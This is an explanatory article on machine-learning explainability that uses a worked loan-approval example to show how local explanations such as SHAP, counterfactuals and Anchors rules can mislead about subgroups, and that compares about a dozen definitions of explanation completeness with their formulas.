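# Generalising from explanations of machine learning models to subgroups, and measuring how complete explanations are

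## What is it to generalise from an explanation to a subgroup?

A machine learning model is a program that turns a description of a case into a prediction, using a formula fitted to past data during training. The description consists of features, such as a loan applicant's income, savings and type of employment. The prediction can be a class, such as "approve" or "reject", or a number, such as the probability of default. Most modern models are too large for anyone to follow step by step. ResNet, a popular image classifier, performs about ten billion arithmetic operations to label a single picture, according to *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018). Researchers have therefore built methods that produce explanations, which are short accounts of why a model gave a particular output.

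Most such explanations concern one prediction, but Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) argue in *ExSum* that readers use them to learn about a model's broader behaviour, such as whether it discriminates or relies on an accidental pattern in its data. To generalise from an explanation to a subgroup is to use explanations of one or a few predictions to infer how the model treats a set of inputs that share a stated property. Examples of subgroups are self-employed applicants and film reviews under 50 words.

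Suppose a loan model, simple enough to check by hand, approves employees with an income of at least 40 (in thousands of some currency), and self-employed people with an income of at least 40 and savings of at least 10. It rejects everyone else.

### The main kinds of explanation

A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to a prediction. In the loan example, income would get a large positive number for an approved employee. SHAP, a common method based on game theory, calculates a feature's number by averaging how much the model's expected output changes when that feature's value becomes known, over all combinations of other features that might already be known.

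A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would change the prediction. For example, a self-employed applicant with an income of 50 and savings of 5 might learn that savings of 10 would have led to approval. Several counterfactuals can be true at once. *DECE* (Cheng, Ming and Qu, 2020) gives the example of a rejected applicant who would have succeeded with an income of $40,000 instead of $30,000, or with a credit score of 700 instead of 600.

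A rule pairs a condition with the prediction that (almost) always follows from it. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) extracts one from a model of online loans: if the credit score is 649 or lower, the model predicts a bad loan.

A surrogate is a simple model that approximates the complicated one. The best-known method, LIME, samples inputs around one case, records the model's outputs for them and fits a weighted sum of features to those outputs. The weights also serve as a feature attribution, so surrogates and feature attributions overlap as categories. Other surrogates, often decision trees, approximate the model across all inputs.

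An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve plots the prediction for one case as one feature varies and the others stay fixed. In the loan model, an employee's curve for savings is flat. The curve for a self-employed person with an income of 50 jumps from "reject" to "approve" at savings of 10. Both curves are correct, but neither helps predict the other.

### Local, subgroup and global explanations

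A local explanation concerns one prediction, a subgroup explanation the model's behaviour on a subgroup, and a global explanation its behaviour on all inputs. Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, offer a definition that puts local and global explanations on one scale. Let f be the model, T a simple candidate model and A a region of the input space. Write L(T, f, A) for how badly T imitates f on A, and Ω(T) for how complex T is. Then T is an explanation of f on A if two conditions hold:

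- L(T, f, A) is within a small tolerance ε of the lowest error that any candidate reaches on A;
- Ω(T) is at most some limit κ, so that a person can read T.

For a global explanation, A is the whole region where people mean to use the model. For a local explanation, A is a ball containing every input within a distance r of the case in question. For a subgroup explanation, A is the set of inputs with the stated property. The definition ties the quality of an explanation to its region, so a low error on one region is no evidence of a low error on another. It also compares T only with other candidates, so the best candidate counts as an explanation even when every simple model imitates f badly.

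Members of a subgroup can lie far apart, and a ball can contain members of different subgroups. For example, two self-employed applicants with incomes of 45 and 400 are far apart, while an employee and a self-employed person with the same income and savings may be close neighbours whom the model treats differently. A local explanation can therefore mix subgroups even when its region is small.

People can name a subgroup in advance, or an algorithm can look for one. *SUBPLEX* (2020) presents groups of similar explanations as a middle ground between an overview of the model and the details of single cases. *Interpretable AI with Local Distillation* (2026) fits a small local model of fuel economy for each of 157 test cars and clusters the cars by those models' coefficients. It repeats the clustering over 100 slightly perturbed refits and forms three final groups based on how often cars landed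 in the same cluster. Such clusters are attractive because they group inputs that the model handles alike, but someone still has to find the property that the members share before a reader can tell whether a new car belongs.

### One true reason, two subgroups

Suppose the loan model assesses 1,000 applicants. Of these, 600 have an income of at least 40, of whom 480 are employees and 120 are self-employed. Sixty of the self-employed applicants with that income have savings below 10. One of the 480 employees gets a loan with the explanation "approved because your income is at least 40". A reader takes this to mean that the model approves everyone with an income of at least 40.

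| Applicants with income of at least 40 | Number | Approved by the model | Reader is right about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 480 | 480 | 480 (100%) |
| Self-employed | 120 | 60 | 60 (50%) |
| Both groups | 600 | 540 | 540 (90%) |

The explanation is true, since that employee would have been rejected with an income below 40. The reader's conclusion is also right nine times in ten, so someone who tests it on a few random applicants above the threshold may well find no exceptions and miss the mistake. But every exception is self-employed, and for that subgroup the conclusion is right no more than half the time. Reading explanations for ten more employees would not help, because each would give the same reason.

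The loan model is hypothetical, but Zhou and colleagues measured a similar failure in a real model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. For one review, SHAP gave the word "memorable" an attribution of 0.48. Of the words at least as positive as "memorable", 3.1% had an attribution of 0.48 or more, so the explanation did not generalise to such words. To cover about 90% of them, Zhou and colleagues had to widen the range of attributions to between −0.01 and 1, which is so wide that it is almost uninformative about the model.

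### Scope and soundness

The scope of an explanation is the set of conclusions about a model that it can support. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, show how much scope varies between explanations of the same prediction. They trained a neural network on credit data and explained one applicant's score in three ways. The feature attribution showed which features mattered most and whether each had raised or lowered the score, but not what would happen if a feature's value rose. The counterfactual explanation showed what to change, but not which features had mattered most. The ICE curves showed how changes would affect that applicant's score, but did not rank the features. None of the three explanations supported conclusions about other applicants, yet all nine people they interviewed assumed that the trends in the ICE curves would hold for others.

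Explanations seldom state which inputs they apply to. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate this with two sentences about films. In a LIME explanation of the sentence containing "not bad", the word "not" counts towards a positive prediction. A reader who assumes the same of the sentence containing "not good" will be wrong, and nothing in the weights indicates this. Ribeiro and colleagues instead propose rules that include their conditions. For example, if "not" and "bad" both occur, the model almost always predicts "positive", and if either word is missing, the rule does not apply. They define a rule's coverage as the share of inputs to which it applies, and its precision as the share of those inputs on which it gives the model's actual prediction. *Adequate and fair explanations* (2020) points out that counterfactual explanations leave out some of the conditions that are sufficient for the outcome,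 so a true reason for one case need not determine the outcome in another.

Soundness is the extent to which an explanation's claims about the model are true, which is separate from the explanation's scope. The employee's explanation in the loan example is sound, but the reader still goes wrong by applying it beyond its scope. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, borrowed the term from logic and described it as "nothing but the truth". In their study of a music recommender, the least sound explanation showed a decision tree with one feature, although the real system combined a hundred trees. They paired soundness with completeness, a word that other researchers define in several competing ways.

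An explanation can also be unsound because it credits a feature that the model uses only for another subgroup. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) studies a model that uses features X1 and X2 on one side of a threshold in X6, and X3 and X4 on the other. For an input on the first side, X3 does not affect the prediction. Its Shapley value (the quantity behind SHAP) is nevertheless K·a3·(x3 − E[X3]), where a3 is the weight of X3 on the second side, E[X3] is its average value, and K is proportional to the probability of being on the second side. X3 receives this credit because part of the calculation treats X6 as unknown and so averages over both sides.

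The loan model has the same structure, with employment type in place of X6 and savings in place of X3. If the features are independent, an approved employee with savings of 5 would see a small negative number beside savings, even though savings make no difference to any employee. The number is a better guide to how savings affect the self-employed than to how they affect this employee.

### What a reader may be trying to infer

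Researchers usually test whether an explanation has taught people anything by asking them to predict the model's outputs. Simulatability, in this sense, is how accurately someone can predict those outputs with the help of an explanation. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, distinguish forward simulation from counterfactual simulation. In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output for an input. In counterfactual simulation, a person sees an input with its output and explanation, then predicts the model's output for an edited version of that input.

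Simulatability also has an older sense. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) uses the word for transparency at the level of the entire model, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) keeps that usage, in which a person can inspect the whole model at once and work out its output. The loan model is simulatable in this sense for anyone who has its rules, but whether it is simulatable in the newer sense depends on which explanation a person has seen.

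Simulatability also differs from faithfulness. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) stresses that an explanation can reflect the model's decision process well and still be of no use to its reader. A simulatability score is normally an average over test inputs. The reader in the loan example would score 90% on applicants above the income threshold, but the score alone would not show that all the errors fell on one subgroup.

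Such a test measures different things depending on what people have to predict. Predicting whether the model will approve one self-employed neighbour involves a single case, so *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) classes it as a local problem. Predicting how the model typically treats self-employed applicants above the threshold involves a subgroup. A good answer would be that about half get loans and that their savings determine which ones. Someone can get the neighbour right by luck without knowing this, and someone who knows only the 50% rate still cannot tell whether the neighbour will be approved. Success at single cases is therefore weak evidence of understanding a subgroup, unless the cases sample that subgroup and its results are reported separately.

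Readers may also want to know where the model errs. This requires facts from outside the model, since an approval is a mistake only if the borrower fails to repay, and the employee's explanation contains nothing about repayment. Explanations can still give hints. In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), users compared explanations from two text classifiers, one of which relied on many features that would not carry over to new data. They were good at picking the better classifier, even though the other was more accurate on the test set, but they were judging whole models. *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022) tested explanations of large errors in sales forecasts. Users who saw them agreed more often that they understood why the model made such errors, though this is weaker evidence of understanding than correctly predicting new errors. Their trust in the model did not change.

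### Why subgroups matter

For developers, a subgroup is often a set of cases on which a model that works well on average fails. *Contrasting Global and Patient-Specific Regression Models via a Neural Network Representation* (2026) describes 30 patients for whom the link between key lung measurements and the outcome differed from that in the rest of the cohort. Fitting models around each patient cut the typical prediction error from 0.83 to 0.73 in this subgroup and from 0.73 to 0.68 for everyone else. A developer who read explanations for only a handful of patients from the majority would have had no reason to suspect that the subgroup differed.

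Auditors need comparisons between groups, because discrimination is a difference in treatment. Cheng and colleagues suggest asking whether people of different genders or ethnic groups would have to take different actions to reach the same predicted income. An auditor cannot tell this from one person's counterfactual. However, a local explanation can give an auditor reason to suspect discrimination. In a model that predicts reoffending, Ribeiro and colleagues found a rule whose conditions included being male and black, and they judged the model unfair for bail decisions. To measure the disparity, an auditor would still have to examine how the model treats comparable people whom the rule does not cover.

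Cheng and colleagues assign subgroup explanations to developers and policy-makers, and assume that people affected by a decision care mainly about their own case. That seems too narrow. A self-employed person who hears from an employed friend that an income of 40 is enough may apply with savings of 5 and be surprised by the rejection. European data protection law gives people subject to automated decisions some claim to an account of the logic involved. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) note in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* that it remains unclear what makes such an account "meaningful", but for this applicant it would have to mention savings.

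## What does it mean for an explanation to be complete?

Researchers use the word "complete" for about a dozen different properties of explanations, and an explanation can have one of them fully but lack most of the others. In the broadest sense, completeness is how much of a model's workings or behaviour an explanation conveys. The definitions differ mainly in what they count as the whole, which may be the model's internal steps, its outputs, the score of a single case or the questions a user might ask. This choice matters when generalising to a subgroup, because only some of these wholes include the subgroup.

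### The whole truth

Kulesza and colleagues borrowed the terms soundness and completeness from formal logic, where a deductive system is complete if it can produce every true statement. They defined an explanation's completeness, or "the whole truth", as the extent to which it describes all of the underlying system. A designer reduces soundness by explaining a weighted sum of features with a set of simpler rules, and reduces completeness by describing only part of the system's reasoning.

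Researchers studying a music recommender varied the completeness of its explanations by adding information in steps. The recommender relied on the tastes of 15 listeners similar to the user. The least complete explanation showed five of these listeners, the song features available to the system and the reasons for choosing a song. The next version showed ten listeners and added the system's confidence in its choice. The most complete showed all 15 listeners and a flow chart of the whole procedure.

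This ranks explanations but does not score them, since nobody can say what share of a recommender a flow chart describes. Someone also has to decide what belongs on the list of things to describe. If designers write that list with typical users in mind, it may leave out the facts that matter for unusual users. The employee's explanation in the loan example is incomplete in this way, since it omits the savings requirement for the self-employed.

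Gilpin and colleagues consider an explanation more complete when it allows people to anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. This definition is closer than most to the problem of generalising, because a subgroup is a set of such situations. However, they also say the goal of completeness is to describe accurately how the system operates, so their term covers much of what Kulesza and colleagues call soundness.

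Gilpin and colleagues add that a perfectly complete explanation of a neural network always exists: a list of all its operations and parameters. For ResNet, that list would contain about 50 million learned parameters. A computer could use it to calculate every output, but a person could anticipate almost none of them, and the definition of completeness doesn't specify who should be able to anticipate them. Gilpin and colleagues see this as a trade-off between completeness and interpretability, and want researchers to judge an explanation method across the whole trade-off curve rather than at one point. They also consider it unethical to offer a simplified description to increase trust if users cannot understand its limitations.

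### Reasoning, output and coverage

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed 361 papers from twelve computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. They grouped the qualities of a good explanation into twelve properties, the "Co-12", one of which is completeness. They divided completeness into reasoning-completeness, the extent to which an explanation describes the model's entire internal workings, and output-completeness, the extent to which it accounts for the model's output.

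A surrogate decision tree that reproduces all 1,000 of the loan model's decisions is output-complete for those applicants, even if it reaches the decisions by different tests. Nauta and colleagues stress that agreement on outputs does not guarantee shared reasoning. They cite a proof that, for any classifier, another can be built with the same outputs and arbitrarily manipulated explanations.

Reasoning-completeness seldom gets a number, and researchers mostly use it to compare types of explanation in words. Output-completeness has several tests:

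- In a preservation check, the tester keeps only the features that the explanation marks as important, and the prediction should stay the same.
- In a deletion check, the tester removes those features, and the prediction should change.
- Fidelity is how closely the predictions implied by an explanation match the model's own, for example the share of inputs on which they agree.

The employee's explanation in the loan example names only income. Suppose this employee has an income of 50 and savings of 5. Replacing the income with 30 leads to rejection, so the explanation passes the deletion check. The result of the preservation check depends on which values the tester fills in for the other features. The approval stands with values from another employee, but becomes a rejection with values from a self-employed person who has savings of 5. If the tester took the values from a random one of the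 600 applicants above the income threshold, the approval would be reversed only one time in ten.

Output-completeness also differs from soundness. In an example from Nauta and colleagues, an explanation that highlights a single relevant pixel in an image may be correct but is probably not enough to produce the prediction. An explanation that highlights the whole image is certainly enough, but it probably gives most pixels the wrong importance.

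In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) collected evaluation metrics from 362 publications and grouped them into 41 families. They acknowledge that completeness and correctness are different ideas, but merge them into one criterion, which they call fidelity (a broader meaning than agreement between predictions). They argue that an explanation misrepresents the model whether it omits relevant features or includes irrelevant ones, and that the two faults are hard to measure separately.

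They treat coverage, defined as whether a method provides an explanation for every input or output, as a separate criterion, whereas Nauta and colleagues had treated it as one way of measuring output-completeness. Only two of the 41 families address coverage, while 18 address fidelity directly and three more do so in part. One coverage family measures the share of inputs for which a method gives a valid explanation. The other, which comes from a single publication, measures the share of output classes that appear in the explanation.

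Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that coverage has few metrics because it is easy to quantify, and they rank it as a bonus, behind fidelity. That seems fair for coverage in their sense, but such coverage doesn't measure how many inputs one explanation applies to, so it is of limited use to someone who wants to generalise. For example, SHAP has full coverage of loan applicants because it can produce a feature attribution for every one, even if none of those attributions holds for a second applicant.

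### Attributions that add up

For feature attributions, completeness often has a narrow mathematical meaning. Additive completeness is the property that the attributions sum to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output. Write f(x) for the output in the case to be explained, f(x′) for the output at a baseline input x′, and φᵢ for the attribution to feature i. Then:

Σᵢ φᵢ = f(x) − f(x′)

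Shapley values have this property. Let N be the set of all n features. For any subset S, let v(S) be the model's output when the features in S have the values of the case and the others have the baseline's values. The Shapley value of feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ over all S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

If we switch the features one at a time from their baseline values to their values in the case, φᵢ is the average change in the output when feature i switches, taken over all possible orders. The fraction in the formula is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. In any one order, the output starts at f(x′) and ends at f(x), so the changes add up to f(x) − f(x′). Their averages, the φᵢ, therefore add up to the same difference.

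Integrated gradients, a method for neural networks, reaches the same total by a different route. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the case and accumulates the slope of the output along each feature:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the case. If the output has no jumps between them, the attributions sum to f(x) − f(x′) by the fundamental theorem of calculus. The loan model's output jumps from rejection to approval and is flat everywhere else, so integrated gradients would give every feature an attribution of 0 although the two outputs differ by 1. Shapley values don't use gradients, so they suit the example better.

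Approval counts as 1 and rejection as 0. The case is the employee with an income of 50 and savings of 5. The baseline is an employee who differs only in having an income of 30. In whatever order the features are switched, the output goes from 0 to 1 when income switches, so income receives 1 while savings and employment type receive 0. These values sum to 1, the difference between the two outputs.

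These attributions don't show how the model treats self-employed applicants. A second model that approves everyone with an income of at least 40, whatever their employment type, would give the same three attributions for the same employee and baseline. The two models disagree about 60 of the 120 self-employed applicants above the income threshold, but nobody could tell from the attributions which model was in use.

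A different baseline changes the attributions but not their sum:

| Baseline (rejected in each case) | Income | Employment type | Savings | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee, income 30, savings 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Self-employed, income 50, savings 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Self-employed, income 30, savings 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

A reader who sees the second or third row at least learns that employment type can matter. But savings still receive 0 because both applicants have the same amount, so the reader does not learn that a self-employed person could get a loan by saving more. Additive completeness guarantees that all of the difference between two outputs is assigned. This is a useful check on the arithmetic of one comparison, but uninformative comparisons satisfy it as well as informative ones do.

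### Concepts that suffice

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a completeness score for explanations in terms of concepts. A concept, for them, is a direction in the space of a network's internal activations, which ideally corresponds to something that people can recognise, such as grass in a photograph. Earlier methods ranked concepts by importance, but Yeh and colleagues pointed out that ten important concepts may still be far from enough to account for the predictions. Their score measures whether a set of concepts is enough, in four steps:

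1. Choose a layer of the network and measure how strongly each part of an input activates each concept there, setting weak values to zero.
2. Discard everything else about the input.
3. Train a small additional network to reconstruct the layer's activations from the concept values alone.
4. Feed the reconstruction through the remaining layers of the original network and record how often the final prediction is correct.

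The completeness score η compares this accuracy with that of the intact model and with random guessing:

η = (accuracy from concepts − accuracy of random guessing) / (accuracy of the model − accuracy of random guessing)

A score of 0 means that predictions from the concepts alone are no more accurate than guessing, and a score of 1 means that they are as accurate as the model's. For a model that classified film reviews with an accuracy of 0.9, Yeh and colleagues found a set of four concepts with a score of 0.97. If guessing is right half the time, predictions from these concepts alone have an accuracy of about 0.89.

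They illustrate the need for such a score with the logical function XOR. In their example, each of m concepts is present with probability 1/2, independently of the others, and the model outputs 1 if an odd number of them are present and 0 otherwise. Someone who knows whether each of m − 1 concepts is present can only guess the output, because the remaining concept determines whether the total is odd. Any m − 1 concepts therefore score 0, and all m together score 1. An explanation can thus list nearly everything the model uses without helping anyone predict its output.

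Yeh and colleagues use the Shapley formula to divide the credit for a completeness score among concepts, with the score η in place of the model's output. The concepts' shares add up to the score of the whole set. In the XOR example, each of the m concepts would receive 1/m, although none is useful without all the others.

The original score measures success at predicting the true labels. Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, replace these with the model's own predictions. Their reason is that whether a borrower actually repays has no bearing on how a concept influences the model's decision. For a single concept c that is either present (+1) or absent (−1), and a model h that outputs +1 or −1, they prove that the best achievable accuracy is:

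½ + ½ × Σ over ℓ = ±1 of |E[h(x) | c(x) = ℓ]| × P(c(x) = ℓ)

The expression E[h(x) | c(x) = ℓ] is the model's average output among inputs where the concept has value ℓ. In the loan example, if the concept is "income of at least 40", the model approves 540 of the 600 applicants who have that income and rejects 60, so its average output for them is 0.8. Its average output for the other 400 is −1. The formula gives ½ + ½ × (0.8 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.4) = 0.94. Rescaling this so that guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1 gives a completeness score of 0.88.

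The same calculation gives a score of 0 for the 120 self-employed applicants above the threshold, even though the explanation looks good overall. All of them have the concept and the model approves exactly half, so the concept predicts its decisions about them no better than a coin toss. Yeh and colleagues offer a version of their score for each class, restricted to the inputs that truly belong to it, and show that the overall score is the average of the class scores, weighted by class size. A class is only one kind of subgroup, and the method seems to allow the same calculation for any other subgroup named in advance.

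Feng and colleagues also argue that the score measures whether a concept is sufficient for a prediction, not whether it is necessary. In the loan example, an income of at least 40 is necessary for approval, since the model approves nobody without it, but it is sufficient only for employees. The reader who took the employee's explanation to hold for everyone mistook a necessary condition for a sufficient one.

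A high completeness score does not show that people understand the concepts either. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that if a set of concepts scores high but makes no sense to people, the network may be relying on concepts that are hard to explain. The additional network in the third step, which had 500 hidden units in their experiments, can also combine the concepts in ways that no reader could follow. In principle, someone could treat every unit of the layer as a concept and get a score near 1 without explaining anything.

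For this reason they added a separate term that rewards concepts whose closest examples resemble one another, and tested the result with 20 people. The test images contained up to 15 shapes, five of which determined the correct labels. Participants looked at ten image patches for each concept and picked the shape the patches shared. They identified all five relevant shapes with the new method, and between 2.75 and 3.9 on average with four other methods. This is good evidence that people could recognise the concepts, but participants did not have to predict the model's output for a new image or a group of images.

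### Known answers and internal parts

All the scores so far have the problem that nobody knows the model's true reasoning. Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023), in *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, avoided this problem by setting the weights of an image classifier by hand. Their images consist of nine cells, and the class depends on which cells contain a certain pattern. One class, for example, requires the pattern in the second or third cell but not in both. They used the weights to derive how much each pixel truly contributed to the score of the correct class.

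They then defined completeness as one minus the average error on the pixels that really contributed. If P is the set of those pixels, E(p) the attribution to pixel p and G(p) its true contribution, both scaled to lie between −1 and 1, then:

completeness = 1 − (1/|P|) × Σ over p in P of | |E(p)| − |G(p)| |

Completeness resembles recall, the share of relevant items that a search finds. A companion measure, compactness, resembles precision because it drops when an explanation highlights pixels that did not contribute. Across 14 attribution methods, completeness ranged from 0.61 for Grad-CAM to 0.91 for integrated gradients, and compactness ranged from 0.01 for RISE to 0.94 for integrated gradients.

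RISE had a completeness of 0.66 despite its near-zero compactness, which counts against merging the two ideas as Dembinsky and colleagues do, at least where the truth is known. The formula also makes the lower completeness scores look better than they are, because an explanation that highlighted nothing would still score above 0 unless every contributing pixel had the maximum contribution. Brandt and colleagues acknowledge that integrated gradients, the best-performing method, had an advantage. It compares an image with darker versions of it, which suits a classifier that looks for the presence of a bright pattern.

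Two details of this benchmark matter for generalising. None of the 14 methods fully showed that an image belonged to a class because a pattern was absent. The loan model uses this kind of reason when it requires no savings from the employee because they are not self-employed. Brandt and colleagues also chose to include in the true explanation only the pixels that did contribute, leaving out those that would have contributed if they had been different. So a method could get a perfect score without mentioning anything like the savings requirement, which plays no part in the employee's case but decides other cases.

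Other researchers study the internal parts of trained networks. They look for a circuit, a small set of components that they believe carries out a particular behaviour. A first test is whether the circuit alone reproduces that behaviour. The completeness test is stricter. It requires that removing any set of components K from the circuit C has the same effect as removing K from the whole network M:

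| F(C∖K) − F(M∖K) | should be small for every K ⊆ C

F measures how well the remaining components perform the behaviour. Suppose a network has two components that can each detect an income of at least 40, and it approves an employee if either fires. A circuit with only the first component reproduces the behaviour perfectly. But removing that component makes the circuit fail, while the whole network still works because it has the second component, so the test shows that the circuit is incomplete. A circuit of n components has 2ⁿ subsets, so for large circuits researchers can only test a sample.

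Even a circuit that passes is complete only for the inputs tested. If all the test cases were employees, a circuit without the component that checks savings could pass, because that component never affects an employee's result.

Merry, Riddle and Warren set a more demanding standard in *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (December 2025). They represent a model as a graph of operations, divide it into parts, and attach to each part a claim about what it does, with evidence for the claim. An explanation has full structural coverage if every operation falls within an explained part. It has full compositional coverage if there is also an explained claim for every way the parts combine.

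Their example is a model with one part that calculates a risk from age and another that calculates a risk from blood pressure. Someone who understands both parts still does not know whether the model adds the two risks or multiplies them. In the loan model, the parts are three tests: whether income is at least 40, whether the applicant is an employee and whether savings are at least 10. Applicants must pass the income test and at least one of the others. A reader who knows only the tests might think that everyone has to pass all three, but a reader who also knows how the tests are combined can work out how the model treats every subgroup.

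By this standard, a feature attribution is not an explanation, because it makes no claim about how the model behaves, though it can be evidence for such a claim. Merry and colleagues applied their test to PREDICT, a model of cardiovascular risk that doctors use in New Zealand, and found the model explainable. They present the test as sufficient but not necessary, so a model that fails it may still be explainable in some other way.

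Coverage measures whether each part has a valid claim, but a claim such as "this part assesses savings" can be valid without mentioning the threshold of 10. The evidence for a claim may also come from experiments, which Merry and colleagues admit can miss unusual inputs. For example, an experiment that included only employees would support the false claim that savings never matter.

### Questions and summaries

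On another view, an explanation is complete if it answers every question a user may have. Gilpin and colleagues come close to this when they write that a "why" question is answered when nobody can keep asking why. They also expect complete explanations to provide relevant responses to questions and stand up to an audit. Completeness then depends on the user as well as the model. The employee may have no further questions after hearing about the income threshold, while a self-employed friend would want to know whether it also applies to them. One could score an explanation by the share of questions it answers, but the score would depend on who chose the questions.

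This view usefully directs attention to what people need to know, but people ask only about what they suspect. The reader in the loan example thinks that the model approves everyone above the threshold, so they have no reason to ask about employment type and would regard the explanation as complete.

When software turns an explanation into prose, a separate measure of completeness is the share of the underlying explanation's content that the text keeps. If an attribution covers ten features and the summary mentions four, the summary keeps 40% of the features, though perhaps much more of the total attribution if those four have the largest attributions. Dembinsky and colleagues recommend evaluating the underlying explanation when a text merely puts it into words, since the text adds nothing new. But a summary can still omit something useful, such as a small attribution to savings that would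 have alerted a reader to the savings requirement. Even a summary that omits nothing is no more informative about other cases than the attribution it describes.

### What each sense implies about unseen subgroups

The right-hand column assumes that an explanation is as complete as possible in the given sense, and that the reader has seen no explanation for any member of the subgroup.

| Sense of completeness | Measure | What a reader can conclude about an unseen subgroup |
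|---|---|---|
| Describes the whole system | Amount of information, with no fixed scale | How the model treats it, if the description includes the rules specific to it |
| Lets people anticipate behaviour in more situations | No formula | How the model treats it, if the reader can use the explanation |
| Reasoning-completeness | Mostly comparison in words | How the model treats it, if the reader can follow the reasoning |
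| Output-completeness | Preservation and deletion checks, fidelity | Nothing from checks on one case; average fidelity can hide errors on a small subgroup |
| Coverage in the sense of Dembinsky and colleagues | Share of inputs or output classes with an explanation | That explanations for its members exist, but not what they contain |
| Additive completeness | Attributions sum to the output difference | Nothing |
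| Concept completeness | η, from 0 (guessing) to 1 (the model's accuracy) | That the concepts suffice there too, if η is exactly 1 and the test data include the subgroup |
| Completeness against a known truth | One minus the average error on contributing pixels | Nothing about features that matter only in other cases |
| Completeness of a circuit | Difference in effect when the same components are removed | Which components matter for it, if the test inputs include its members |
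| Structural and compositional coverage | Share of parts and of combinations explained | How the model treats it, if the claims are precise and true for its members |
| Answers every question | Share of a list of questions | How the model treats it, if someone asks |
| Completeness of a written summary | Share of the underlying explanation kept | No more than from the underlying explanation |

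## How can one measure how far an explanation reaches?

Anyone who can run the model can measure an explanation's reach, even though readers cannot see it. In the loan example, a tester would turn the employee's explanation into the rule "if income is at least 40, the model approves" and count the applicants whose income is at least 40. They make up 600 of the 1,000 applicants, so the rule's coverage is 60%. Its precision is the reader's success rate from the earlier example, which is 90% overall but only 50% among the 120 self-employed applicants the rule covers.

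More formally, let x be the explained case, f the model and D a distribution from which the tester draws inputs z. Write A(z) = 1 if z meets all the conditions of rule A. Then:

coverage(A) = P(A(z) = 1)

precision(A) = P(f(z) = f(x) | A(z) = 1)

A rule's precision is the average of its precision on each subgroup it covers, weighted by subgroup size. Here it is 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%. High precision therefore limits a rule's errors on a subgroup only if the subgroup is large. If a rule has precision τ and a subgroup makes up a share s of the covered inputs, the precision within that subgroup is at least 1 − (1 − τ)/s. For τ = 0.95 and a subgroup of 20%, the precision is at least 75%. For a subgroup of 5% or less, the rule could be wrong about every member.

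### How the Anchors algorithm finds a rule

Ribeiro and colleagues designed the Anchors algorithm to find the widest rule that is precise enough. An anchor is a rule that holds for the explained case and has a precision of at least τ, which they set to 0.95. Nobody can calculate the exact precision for a complicated model, so they ask only that the rule probably meets the threshold:

maximise coverage(A), subject to P(precision(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

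Here δ is the accepted risk of error. The number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of features, so the algorithm builds a rule step by step:

1. Start with an empty rule, which applies to every input.
2. Form candidates by adding one more condition that is true of the explained case.
3. Sample inputs that satisfy each candidate, run the model on them and estimate the candidate's precision.
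4. If any candidate reaches the threshold with enough confidence, return the one with the widest coverage. Otherwise, keep the most precise candidate and go back to step 2.

Step 3 takes most of the computation. To save samples, the algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each candidate's precision. It draws new samples only for the current leader and the rival with the highest upper bound, and stops when the leader's lower bound exceeds the rival's upper bound, within a small tolerance. Even so, explaining one classification of a film review by Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, took an average of 513 seconds. *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) cut this to 59 seconds by reusing half-finished rules from similar inputs.

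Take the employee with an income of 50 and savings of 5. Suppose that four in five of the 400 applicants with lower incomes are also employees, which makes 800 employees and 200 self-employed people in all. Leaving savings aside, the algorithm would compare these rules:

| Rule | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 100% | 54% |
| Employee | 80% | 60% |
| Income of at least 40 | 60% | 90% |
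| Income of at least 40, and employee | 48% | 100% |

With a threshold of 0.95, the algorithm would reject the income rule and add "employee". At 0.85, it would stop at the income rule, which is wrong for half the self-employed applicants it covers.

Suppose the applicant is instead self-employed, with an income of 50 and savings of 15. Once the rule contained the income condition, adding "self-employed" would lower its precision to 50%, while adding "savings of at least 10" would raise it to 100%. A reader would learn of the savings requirement from this second anchor, and the two anchors together cover all 540 approvals.

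Wide anchors can also expose faults. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a system that answered questions about a photograph of a dog, and found that the word "What" alone was an anchor for the answer "dog". The system gave that answer even when they asked what floor the picture showed. Anchors tend to be longer for inputs near a decision boundary. In the model of online loans, a low credit score was enough to predict a bad loan, but for scores between 649 and 699 the anchor for a good loan also included the size of the loan.

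Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *A Sea of Words*, point out that the published code for text looks by default for the shortest rule instead of the one with the highest coverage, because calculating coverage requires a collection of documents that users may not have. In their example, the words "great", "not", "bad" and "fine" anchor a positive classification of a restaurant review, with a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.12.

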